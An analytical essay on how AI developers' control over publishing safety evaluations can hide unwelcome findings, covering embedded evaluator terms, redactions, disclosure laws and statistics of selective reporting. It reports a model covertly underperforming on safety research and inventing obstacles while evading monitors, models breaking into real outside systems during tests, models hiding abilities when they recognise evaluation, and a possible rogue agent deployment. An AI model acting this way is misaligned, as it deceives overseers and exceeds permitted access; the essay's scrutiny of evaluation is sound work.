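METR negotiated better terms for a pilot in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information, but had no right to approve the public report. METR used this freedom to publish the unwelcome conclusion that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission). METR did not think the agents could have made such a deployment very hard to stop.

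The pilot still left room for selection. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which non-public information METR could use. Until it gave that approval, the company could leave the pilot without public notice. A company could therefore have read METR's findings about its own models and then withdrawn. The public report lists four participants, and readers cannot tell whether any others withdrew.

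Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it acknowledges was subjective. Some interesting supporting details were removed without any note in the text. METR stands by its conclusions but writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

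### The dispute over publication rights

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". A month after Amodei's statement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two anonymous people familiar with the talks.

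According to these sources, the companies feared that reports could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working inside one company could take its secrets to a rival. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Another person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can also be what the company considers a crucial secret, which leads to arguments and redactions.

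*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the sources, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, while it kept a right to review and sign off reports by firms that were still getting to know its models.

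OpenAI denied wanting a right of approval over entire reports. According to the company, it usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can tell readers when the cuts are large. If this is accurate, OpenAI's position had changed since 2025, when its contracts required written approval.

The replies do not contradict the main claim. Anonymous sources in a negotiation may want to put pressure on the other side, but Anthropic itself confirmed that it could refuse to approve a new firm's report. A company may have a good reason to want this right, since an inexperienced evaluator could misread a test. But under such terms, an evaluator can publish an unwelcome finding only if the company agrees.

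### The terms announced since October

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reported. Anthropic said it can still require narrow redactions because some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

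On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first evaluators to work inside the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
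|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | A team on site for six weeks |
| Control of the report | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations | Transluce has editorial control |
| What the company can seek to remove | Narrow redactions | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
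| Further limits | Anthropic can refuse some requests for information | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees tell it | Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can tell readers | Whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

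The METR column's entries on refused requests and on disclosing redactions come from assessments that METR published in November. METR had been working with Anthropic since August.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI includes a rule against selection by result. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let OpenAI ask for a redaction to protect confidential information, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This rules out the most obvious abuse but is harder to enforce in less obvious cases. Almost everything an evaluator sees inside a company is confidential, so a company that dislikes a finding can usually find another reason to object to the evidence.

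Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo about a failed safeguard and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers would then know that something was missing, though not what it was. Under the silent exit in METR's pilot, they would not have known that anything was missing.

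The restriction on internal-only models can bias the published record even though it applies regardless of results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff will have access to at least one such model but may publish only what they find in released ones. A company may decide whether to release a model based on what evaluators find. Suppose they test ten models and find danger in three, and the company withholds two of those three because of the findings and releases the other eight. The public would read about eight models, one of them dangerous. The company would have acted responsibly in withholding the two, but the published record would understate how often evaluators found its models dangerous.

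Transluce will give its unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could compare it with the published version to see whether OpenAI had removed the worst findings. The public could not make that comparison, although Transluce can say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

Critics think OpenAI promised more than this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that outside researchers would get employee-level access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, although it plans a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but agrees that the arrangement does not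 fulfil Altman's pledge. Goodfire's work is meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the public may see only part of it.

### Conclusions without the evidence

From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Such a speedup could be dangerous because it leaves less time to find and fix safety problems. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

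*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. A factor as low as 1.3 or as high as three would not have surprised the team. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up. That is a plausible reason for withholding methods and training data, but with those details redacted, outsiders who doubt the estimate have to trust either METR or Anthropic.

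On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which partly disagreed with the company. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic did not keep this disagreement from readers, which is good evidence that its redaction rights were not a veto.

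According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it also said the true factor could plausibly be above two. The public statement matched the central estimate but left out this uncertainty. Trade secrecy does not explain the omission very well, since admitting that the factor might be slightly above two would tell a competitor little about how to achieve it. Anthropic may have been simplifying for a general audience, but the wording alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

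Missing evidence can also make a reassuring conclusion less convincing. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk of catastrophe from models automating its research was low. METR (2026) judged that the evidence Anthropic had published would probably not have been enough to support this conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the other material METR saw: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. If this material provided the missing support, a company trying only to look safe would have had good reason to publish it.

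### Unwelcome findings that developers published

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) is probably the strongest evidence that developers sometimes publish bad news about their own models. OpenAI staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. The company then compared matched coding tasks and found that Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research, against about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. An earlier model showed almost no gap. OpenAI also reported that its monitors had mostly missed the behaviour and that the company had not found the exact cause.

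This finding was damaging because it concerned a flagship model, showed that OpenAI's monitoring had failed, and raised doubts about safety research that relied on the model. It came from the company's own staff and experiments, so OpenAI could probably have kept it private for some time.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company judged that the models had behaved badly, though it could have blamed the error alone. It concluded that they had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

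The second case is weaker evidence of a willingness to publish bad news. The owners of the systems might have discovered the break-ins, so silence would have been risky. Still, if the company had disclosed the break-ins only because it had to, it could have left out its criticism of the models.

Examples like these show that developers sometimes publish findings of danger, but not how often they withhold them. Two published findings could be the only two, or two of twenty. A surprising finding about a well-known model is also more interesting to publish than a routine one. The unpublished evaluations may include many with dull or ambiguous results that nobody had time to write up.

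### Secrets, dangerous details and unwelcome results

The two main reasons companies give for not publishing information from an evaluation are that a competitor could use it and that a criminal could use it. Both can be good reasons. But someone trying to correct for missing results needs to know whether the chance of publication depends on the result, and that chance can depend on the result even if the company does not want to hide bad news.

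Suppose a company removes every detail that would help someone make a weapon, whatever the test found. A model that fails the test produces few such details, while a model that passes may produce pages of working instructions. Even if the company applied this rule evenly, it would remove much more from reports that find danger. It could avoid this bias by publishing the score and withholding only the instructions, so that readers still learn what the model can do.

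Trade secrets can also discourage a company from publishing unfavorable results. If an unusual training method taught a model to deceive its users, a full explanation would reveal the method, whereas a report on an honest model would need no such explanation. The company could still publish the finding without explaining the cause.

The published terms sometimes make it possible to distinguish between motives for withholding information. If the evaluator publishes an unwelcome conclusion and the company removes only the evidence, as with METR's November review, the company has not hidden the result. A rule that existed before the test, such as the ban on reporting results from internal-only models, can't have been a response to the result, although the result may have influenced which models stayed internal.

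In other cases the documents don't settle the question. OpenAI's 2025 contracts let it refuse approval, its system cards include outside findings only where "relevant", and a company in METR's pilot could leave for any reason. Delays are also ambiguous, because a company might ask for one to fix a dangerous flaw before criminals learn of it or to get past a product launch. An evaluator who agreed to wait would publish the same report either way. The evaluator may have a good idea of the reason, but readers will know it only if the agreement lets the evaluator explain it.

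### What would reveal a missing evaluation

Readers can notice a missing evaluation only if some record shows that it took place. Several proposals and laws would make AI evaluations more transparent, but most improve existing reports.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reports on chemical and biological evaluations. A developer who follows it states what result would have changed its conclusion and whether it registered this in advance. For example, if a developer recorded beforehand that 50% on a virology test would count as dangerous, and then concludes that a model scoring 45% is not dangerous, readers can be confident that it did not move the threshold after seeing the score. This makes it harder to reinterpret an unwelcome result, but it doesn't reveal evaluations that the developer ran and didn't report. A developer could meet the requirement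 for all eight tests in a system card and say nothing about two others.

The *Evaluation Cards* collection does not show why a score is missing. It may be that nobody ran the test, that someone ran it and withheld the score (the file drawer), or that the score is in a document the researchers did not find. A gap is more suspicious when a developer reported the same test for three models in a row and dropped it for the fourth. The test might have become too easy to be useful, or the fourth model might have done badly, and readers rarely have a second source to check.

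Preregistration under a protocol such as PREP-eval could reveal more if evaluators published their plans, but only about the tests they register, as with trials in economics. AI evaluations are harder to preregister because developers test many intermediate versions of a model, often automatically, and could hardly write a separate plan for each. They could instead register one plan for the whole series, but it would have to specify which versions they will report, so that they couldn't test twenty and publish only the most reassuring score.

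California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its own safety framework, along with the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The developer must also summarize for the state its assessments of risks from using models internally. It may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

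SB 53 makes it illegal to omit some evaluations, but it gives readers no way to discover an omission. The developer writes the framework, so it largely decides which assessments the duty covers, and a summary can combine many tests into one conclusion. The law's whistleblower protections may help more, because an employee who knows about a suppressed finding can report it to the authorities. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those reports would reveal harm or a loss of control that had already happened, but not a worrying test score.

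New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The 72-hour deadline makes it harder to delay disclosing an incident. Neither requirement makes developers list the evaluations they have run, so a company could comply with both and still withhold an unwelcome result.

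Illinois's SB 315 may come closest to revealing unreported evaluations. It also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to a company's internal records could compare the tests it ran with the tests it reported. Whether the audits will reveal unreported evaluations depends on whether auditors have to make that comparison and can publish what they find.

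Evaluators inside the companies could start sooner. Transluce will review some of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations and many transcripts from earlier tests, so it may find results that were never in a system card. But OpenAI decides which records Transluce can see. Counting unreported evaluations would require a complete log of the company's tests, including those on models it never released.

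## What selection does to findings of danger and findings of no danger

Nobody outside the companies has such a log, so readers cannot count the missing evaluations. They can still check whether a published result holds up when someone tests the same system again. The replication rate leaves out findings of no danger. For those, the equivalent is the repeat rate, the share that come out the same way in a second test. The calculations below on selection and repeat rates use invented figures for illustration.

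### Withholding findings of danger

Suppose evaluators test 1,000 AI systems once each, and 200 of them have some hazard, such as the ability to plan a serious cyberattack. The test detects the hazard in half of those 200 systems and gives a false alarm for 5% of the 800 safe ones.

| | Finding of danger | Finding of no danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System has the hazard | 100 | 100 | 200 |
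| System is safe | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| All systems | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 860 findings of no danger, 100 (11.6%) are wrong. If evaluators rerun the test on those 860 systems, 722 of the safe ones and 50 of the hazardous ones pass again. The repeat rate is 772 out of 860, or 89.8%.

If developers withhold every finding of danger, both figures stay the same, because neither calculation uses the 140 alarms. Write h for the base rate of the hazard, d for the share of hazards the test detects and f for its false alarm rate. Then

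share of reassurances that are wrong = h(1 − d) ÷ [ h(1 − d) + (1 − h)(1 − f) ] and

repeat rate = [ h(1 − d)² + (1 − h)(1 − f)² ] ÷ [ h(1 − d) + (1 − h)(1 − f) ].

A publication probability for findings of no danger would multiply every term and cancel, just as it does for significant results in the sciences.

The public does not see 14% of the evaluations, including all 100 correct detections. The unseen results are the more informative ones, because a finding of danger raises the probability that a system has the hazard from 20% to 71%, while a finding of no danger lowers it only to 11.6%.

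A reader with a list of all 1,000 tested systems could learn something from which ones had no published result. If developers withheld every finding of danger and nothing else, a system with no published result would have a 71% chance of being hazardous. But developers also leave findings of no danger unpublished. If half of those were missing too, 570 systems would have no published result, and 150 of them (26%) would be hazardous. That is not much above the base rate of 20%, so the missing findings of no danger would make the withheld findings of danger much harder to spot.

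### Reporting one clean run out of five

Suppose that a developer evaluates each system five times and reports no danger if at least one run finds none. If a system is hazardous, all five runs detect the hazard only 3% of the time, so the developer reports no danger the other 97% of the time. The table compares this rule with a single evaluation and with a cautious rule that requires all five runs to find no danger.

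| Rule | Findings of no danger | Share that are wrong | Repeat rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluation | 860 | 11.6% | 89.8% |
| Five evaluations, at least one clean | 994 | 19.5% | 86.2% |
| Five evaluations, all clean | 625 | 1.0% | 94.6% |

Under the lenient rule, developers report danger in only six of the 200 hazardous systems. Their reassurances now add almost no information, since a reader who knew nothing about the tests would already have put the chance of a hazard at 20%. Yet the repeat rate falls by less than four percentage points. Someone who repeated 100 of these evaluations could not detect that drop, because the margin of error would be six or seven points. The drop was easier to detect in the earlier example, where five attempts at a significant result lowered the replication rate from 66% to 49%.

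The cautious rule uses the same five runs and gives far more reliable reassurances, but it also raises false alarms for 181 of the 800 safe systems. A reader who sees one clean run needs to know which rule the developer followed.

### A test that detects nothing

A test can also be so weak that it raises an alarm for 5% of systems whether or not they have the hazard. Its findings of no danger are wrong 20% of the time, because 20% of all systems have the hazard, and they repeat 95% of the time. The next table shows how the results change as the test improves, with one evaluation per system.

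| Share of hazards detected | Wrong findings of no danger | Repeat rate, no danger | Repeat rate, danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.0% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 17.4% | 92.4% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 11.6% | 89.8% | 37.1% |
| 90% | 2.6% | 92.8% | 74.5% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 95.0% | 84.2% |

A useless test that misses the same hazards every time has the same repeat rate for findings of no danger as a test that catches every hazard. The repeat rate is lowest for tests in between, which catch a hazardous system on one occasion and miss it on another. A high repeat rate for findings of no danger is therefore very weak evidence of safety.

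The repeat rate for findings of danger, by contrast, rises steadily with the quality of the test, from 5% to 84%. Repeating these findings can therefore expose a weak test, but outsiders lose this check if developers withhold them.

### Repeats with the same blind spot

These calculations assume that misses are random, so a second run has the same chance of catching the hazard as the first. But whatever caused a miss will often still be present in the second run. Suppose the test still detects half the hazardous systems, but always the same half, because the evaluators' prompts never bring out the dangerous ability in the other 100. Those 100 systems pass every time, which raises the repeat rate from 89.8% to 95.6%.

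Repeating the evaluation doesn't help either if the misses all come from the same weak elicitation. In that case, 13.9% of the systems that pass five times in a row are hazardous, compared with only 1% when misses are independent. The 13.9% is higher than the 11.6% after a single run because random false alarms remove some safe systems in the repeat runs, while the same 100 hazardous systems pass every time.

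The STREAM standard, from McCaslin and colleagues, addresses part of this problem. They point out that readers of a model report often can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits, poor elicitation or safeguards that were active during the test. They ask developers to describe their elicitation, state which safeguards were on and report results under other test conditions. Retesting with new prompts and better tools is a more useful check on a reassuring result than rerunning the old test.

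### What zero failures can establish

A clean result still has some value as evidence, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much. In a red-team evaluation, testers try to make a model misbehave, often by sending it harmful requests. If the model fails on each request with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n clean requests, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

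AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, has 520 items. A model that fails on none of them has an upper bound of 0.57% on its failure rate, or about one failure in 174 requests. This bound is reassuring about mild harms but not about a harm where one failure in 10,000 would be too many. The table gives Kaur's figures for the chance that a model with a given failure rate completes a test without failing.

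| True failure rate | 520 requests | 2,100 requests | 10,000 requests | 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to fail once in 100 requests or once in 200. After 520 requests without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result lowers it only to 44%. Kaur does not conclude that such test suites are worthless, but argues that for rare and catastrophic failures, developers should stop asking for bigger tests and rely on other kinds of evidence.

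The rule of three applies to any count of zero. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. With ten papers, the upper bound on the true share of papers that cite such a check is 27.8%. Navaie treats this as a pilot for a larger sample, but the result suggests that independent checks are uncommon in the field.

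The 3/n rule fails when a developer chooses which attempt to publish. A model with a failure rate of 0.57% has a 5% chance of a clean run on 520 requests. If a developer runs five fresh sets of 520 and publishes one clean set, the chance of getting at least one clean set to publish is 23%. Readers who didn't know about the other four sets would still use 3/n. If they knew about those sets but not their results, they would need a bound of about 4.6/n, or 0.88%.

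The requests also have to be independent, but many are variations on a few templates. With 25 variations per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, Kaur's correction would count 520 requests as about 150 independent ones. A skilled attacker who sends 100 messages, each building on the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. The bound also holds only for requests like those in the test. Kaur found that the prompts in two popular test sets resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries, although ordinary queries may not look much like real attacks either.

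Developers rarely publish enough data for these calculations. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on leading models and found only one measure of harm for which the developer gave the exact numbers of failures and trials.

### Checking the test on a model that has the hazard

For tests of all kinds, Kaur measures the value of a clean result by comparing two rates: how often the procedure brings out harm in a hazardous model (q₁) and how often it does so in an acceptable one (q₀). A clean result multiplies the odds that the model is hazardous by

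(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀).

For the useless test, both rates are 5%, so the ratio is one and the odds don't change. An attack's high success rate on hazardous models is not enough, because the ratio also depends on how often the attack works on acceptable ones. If an attack works on 90% of hazardous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt cuts the odds that a model is hazardous by a factor of nine. If it works on 85% of acceptable models instead, five failed attempts cut those odds by a factor of less than eight.

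To measure q₁, evaluators need a positive control, a model already known to have the hazard. If the test misses the hazard in that model, a clean result on another model means little. A positive control would distinguish the useless test from the perfect one, which the repeat rate for findings of no danger cannot do. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the hazard in them.

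A positive control can lead evaluators to overestimate how well a test works if the new model recognises the test and hides its ability while the control model does not. The control model's result would still be worth publishing, because a test that misses the ability in the control model almost certainly doesn't work.

### A null result from a biology laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing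 human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The difference is not statistically significant. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible both with AI cutting beginners' success rate by about three-quarters and with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

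The interval is so wide because only about 6% of participants completed the core tasks, whereas Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. If AI doubled the odds, two trials of this size would both fail to detect it 41% of the time. Someone who had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely, and who learned only that the result was null, should still put the chance of a doubling at about 40%.

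Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result. The team thinks the trial gives some confidence that there was no large effect. That seems fair for the models and beginners it tested. The result surprised many experts, who had expected AI to help more.

The other outcomes show how much selection could have mattered. With AI, 69% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% without it (p = 0.059). Among those who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 62%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). A team could have put that comparison in the headline to suggest danger, or reported only the counts of four and five to reassure readers. Hong and colleagues had registered the main outcome, so readers would have noticed a switch. They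 also published the other results, along with a pooled estimate, made after the fact, that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The results were very different for computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The two results are compatible because answering questions about biology is a different task from handling cells. In Zhang's study, the models working alone often did better than the beginners who used them, so the beginners were not getting the most out of the models. Hong and colleagues suspect the same of their participants, 40% of whom never uploaded an image for the AI to analyse.

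Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that bad advice from the AI partly explains the laboratory result. Some readers took that result as evidence that hands-on skill is the main barrier. In the DNA task, the original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having asked for the right ones. But many had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the AI made in the study.

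An exact repeat of the trial, with the same models and the same training for participants, might well find nothing again. It would miss the same things as the first trial, and it would reveal little about what a beginner could do with a current model. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, according to reflections by Luca Righetti, one of its co-authors, published by METR (2026). Righetti suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use for each release.

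### When developers weigh many kinds of evidence

A developer could object that this argument concerns single tests, and that nobody judges a model safe from one test alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, argues from eight main claims that the risk from misaligned models is low. The claims cover what the models can do and the safeguards that would limit the harm. METR's post makes a similar point about the laboratory trial, which Righetti describes as one source of evidence among several.

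The objection is right that testing alone is not enough for the rarest failures. Navaie notes that commercial aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a test would need three billion hours without a failure to show this. Regulators in such fields also require backup systems and continuing checks on the assumptions behind a safety claim. AI developers have good reason to combine evidence in the same way.

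This helps more when the different kinds of evidence fail for different reasons. Suppose a developer clears a system only if it passes three different tests, each of which misses half of the hazardous systems. If the misses are independent, 3.5% of the cleared systems are hazardous, compared with 12.7% if all three tests miss the same systems. A model that recognises when it is being evaluated could cause this kind of shared error, and Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

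Comparisons with earlier models can also pass on errors. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons partly because it differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the same weaknesses. This is reasonable if the company was right about Mythos 5.1, but if it was wrong about that model, it is probably wrong about Opus 5.5 too.

Selection can also occur when people weigh many kinds of evidence, even if nobody withholds a result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology problems. No team's report scored above three out of ten for feasibility, but 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Somebody has to decide how much each fact counts, and a developer hoping to release a model may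 give more weight to the reassuring feasibility scores without noticing. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below the threshold but wants to know what score would have crossed it, and doubts that the method would predict a sudden jump in ability.

Some evidence suggests that unwelcome facts do change these judgments. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents came from a configuration error rather than a planned test of alignment, so a company that looked only at its planned tests might have missed them.

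A developer could check the whole process in the same way as a single test. It could give its assessors a model with a hazard they don't know about, let them use every kind of evidence they normally would, and count how often they clear the model.

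## Experiments on choosing AI scores and attempts to repeat AI findings

A developer can report its most reassuring run only if it has run a test more than once, and no public record shows how often that happens with safety tests. The evidence is better for a public chatbot leaderboard, where some companies tested many versions of a model and published the score of one.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

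Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by users' votes. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores that work much like chess ratings. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test several private variants on Chatbot Arena at once and publish only the best score. From January to March 2025, they automatically collected 5,864 contests between models and asked each model who had made it. They identified 27 private variants from Meta shortly before its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic laboratories. They couldn't see the variants' final scores, so they don't know how much any company gained.

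Picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues simulated this gain and reported about 100 points for ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points for 20 variants in their detailed account. These figures can't both describe the same simulation. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87. The first figure therefore implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants, and the second implies about 27.

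Arena replied that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily and that it determined the whole result. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with luck in the votes. If one variant really is better, it deserves its high score, and the company did nothing wrong by picking it. Arena ran its own simulation with identical models and estimated that choosing the best of 50 after 3,000 votes would add about 11 points. This advantage would fade as more people voted. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about six points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high.

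Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a model from the AI company Cohere without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise, but a company that can choose to publish only the higher score benefits from that noise. With margins of error of about 20 points, as in this test, the highest score among 27 identical copies would be about 20 points too high on average.

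Neither side is neutral. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own rules.

Arena has since changed how it labels scores, but it has not adopted the paper's main recommendation to publish every score permanently. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated on 30 April 2026, companies may still test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. If a company releases one of these variants, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. Companies that want a score on the leaderboard before the official release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release.

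The fresh votes act as a replication on new data and gradually remove the luck from the published score. Readers still don't learn how many variants did worse. Fresh votes also can't correct for a developer tuning its model to the requests Arena's users tend to make. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the requests Cohere received through Arena in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. When they trained a model mostly on Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Arena objects that the related test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to real votes.

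### The winner's curse on current benchmarks

Luck also inflates the top score when every company submits a single model, because the leader is usually both a good model and lucky in the tasks it was tested on. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this winner's curse on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller set of tasks from a benchmark, ranked the models on it, and recorded how far the winner's score on those tasks exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled down the average excess to account for the full benchmark's larger size.

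The top scores were too high by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points, and by more than one point on half of the benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two models shared the lead at 79.2%, and the correction lowers both to 78.3%. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. Xu and colleagues could not clearly separate the top 13 of the 173 models.

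The method was tested by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and by 0.73 points after it. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the bias takes four times as many tasks. The correction covers only the models on the leaderboard. If a company chose its entry from several private attempts, that choice may also have inflated the score in a way the method can't detect.

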